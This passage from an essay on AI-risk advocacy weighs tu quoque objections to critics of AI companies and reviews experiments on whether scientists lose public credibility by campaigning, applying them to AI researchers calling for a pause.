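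The heads of AI companies can also make this argument when they ask governments to slow everyone down. They may have little right to scold their rivals, but a request for a law doesn't become bad because of who makes it. Their interests are a reason to read the proposal closely, in case it would mostly hurt smaller competitors.

An AI engineer might also tell Dana, "Let's see you do better!" In a later paper, Todd connects this retort to a norm that critics should be better than the people they criticise. Dana fails to meet this norm if the standard is skill at building AI models, but she meets it if the standard is avoiding building dangerous ones, since she has never built any.

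### What advocacy costs scientists

Experts have the knowledge that Dana lacks, but they may fear that campaigning will make the public trust them less. John Kotcher saw this concern first-hand during four years as a communications officer at America's National Academy of Sciences, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

In a 2014 experiment, published in 2017, Kotcher and colleagues tested whether the fear was justified. Over 1,200 American adults each read a short biography of a fictional expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article by one of the researchers in The Conversation. IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn't Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change* reports that the biography described him as either a climate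 scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station. The post had six versions. The mildest kind only reported a finding, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, while others called for action. Participants then rated his credibility and motives.

Skeptical Science's *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* reports that Wilson lost credibility when he proposed building more nuclear power plants, but not when he called for a strong effort against climate change or strict limits on emissions from coal power plants. The coal proposal was also specific, so specificity alone can't explain the difference. People may have reacted to nuclear power itself, or to hearing a climate scientist recommend something they didn't expect.

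The findings come from one post by a stranger whom nobody attacked, whereas a real scientist who campaigns for years will face opponents who question her motives every time she speaks. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned in a commentary that scientists shouldn't treat them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

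Later research suggests that the subject matters. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared how trust in scientists as a whole was affected when scientists only gave information, backed a controversial solution, or backed an uncontroversial one. Taking a side in party politics seems to be riskier than backing a policy. In more recent online experiments, Americans found politically neutral academics the most credible, and trusted others less the more strongly their posts favored the left or the right.

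If these results carry over to AI, a researcher could probably call for a serious effort to reduce the danger without losing much public trust. Calling for a halt to training might be more like recommending nuclear power, and endorsing a candidate would be riskier still. But this is a guess, because the experiments didn't test statements about AI, and a warning of extinction may sound stranger to people than anything Dr Wilson said.

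Scientists' own ideas about their role may also hold them back. Finnerty (2024), in *Scientists as Activists*, surveyed 329 scientists in 41 countries and found that those who saw science and activism as compatible took part in more environmental activism. This belief predicted their involvement better than the strength of their identity as scientists did. The survey can't show whether the belief or the activism came first, since scientists who have already protested have good reason to decide that protesting doesn't compromise their objectivity.

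The credibility experiments also measured only the public's opinion, so they can't show whether Jeff Clune was right to worry about his career, which depended on what other researchers thought of him.
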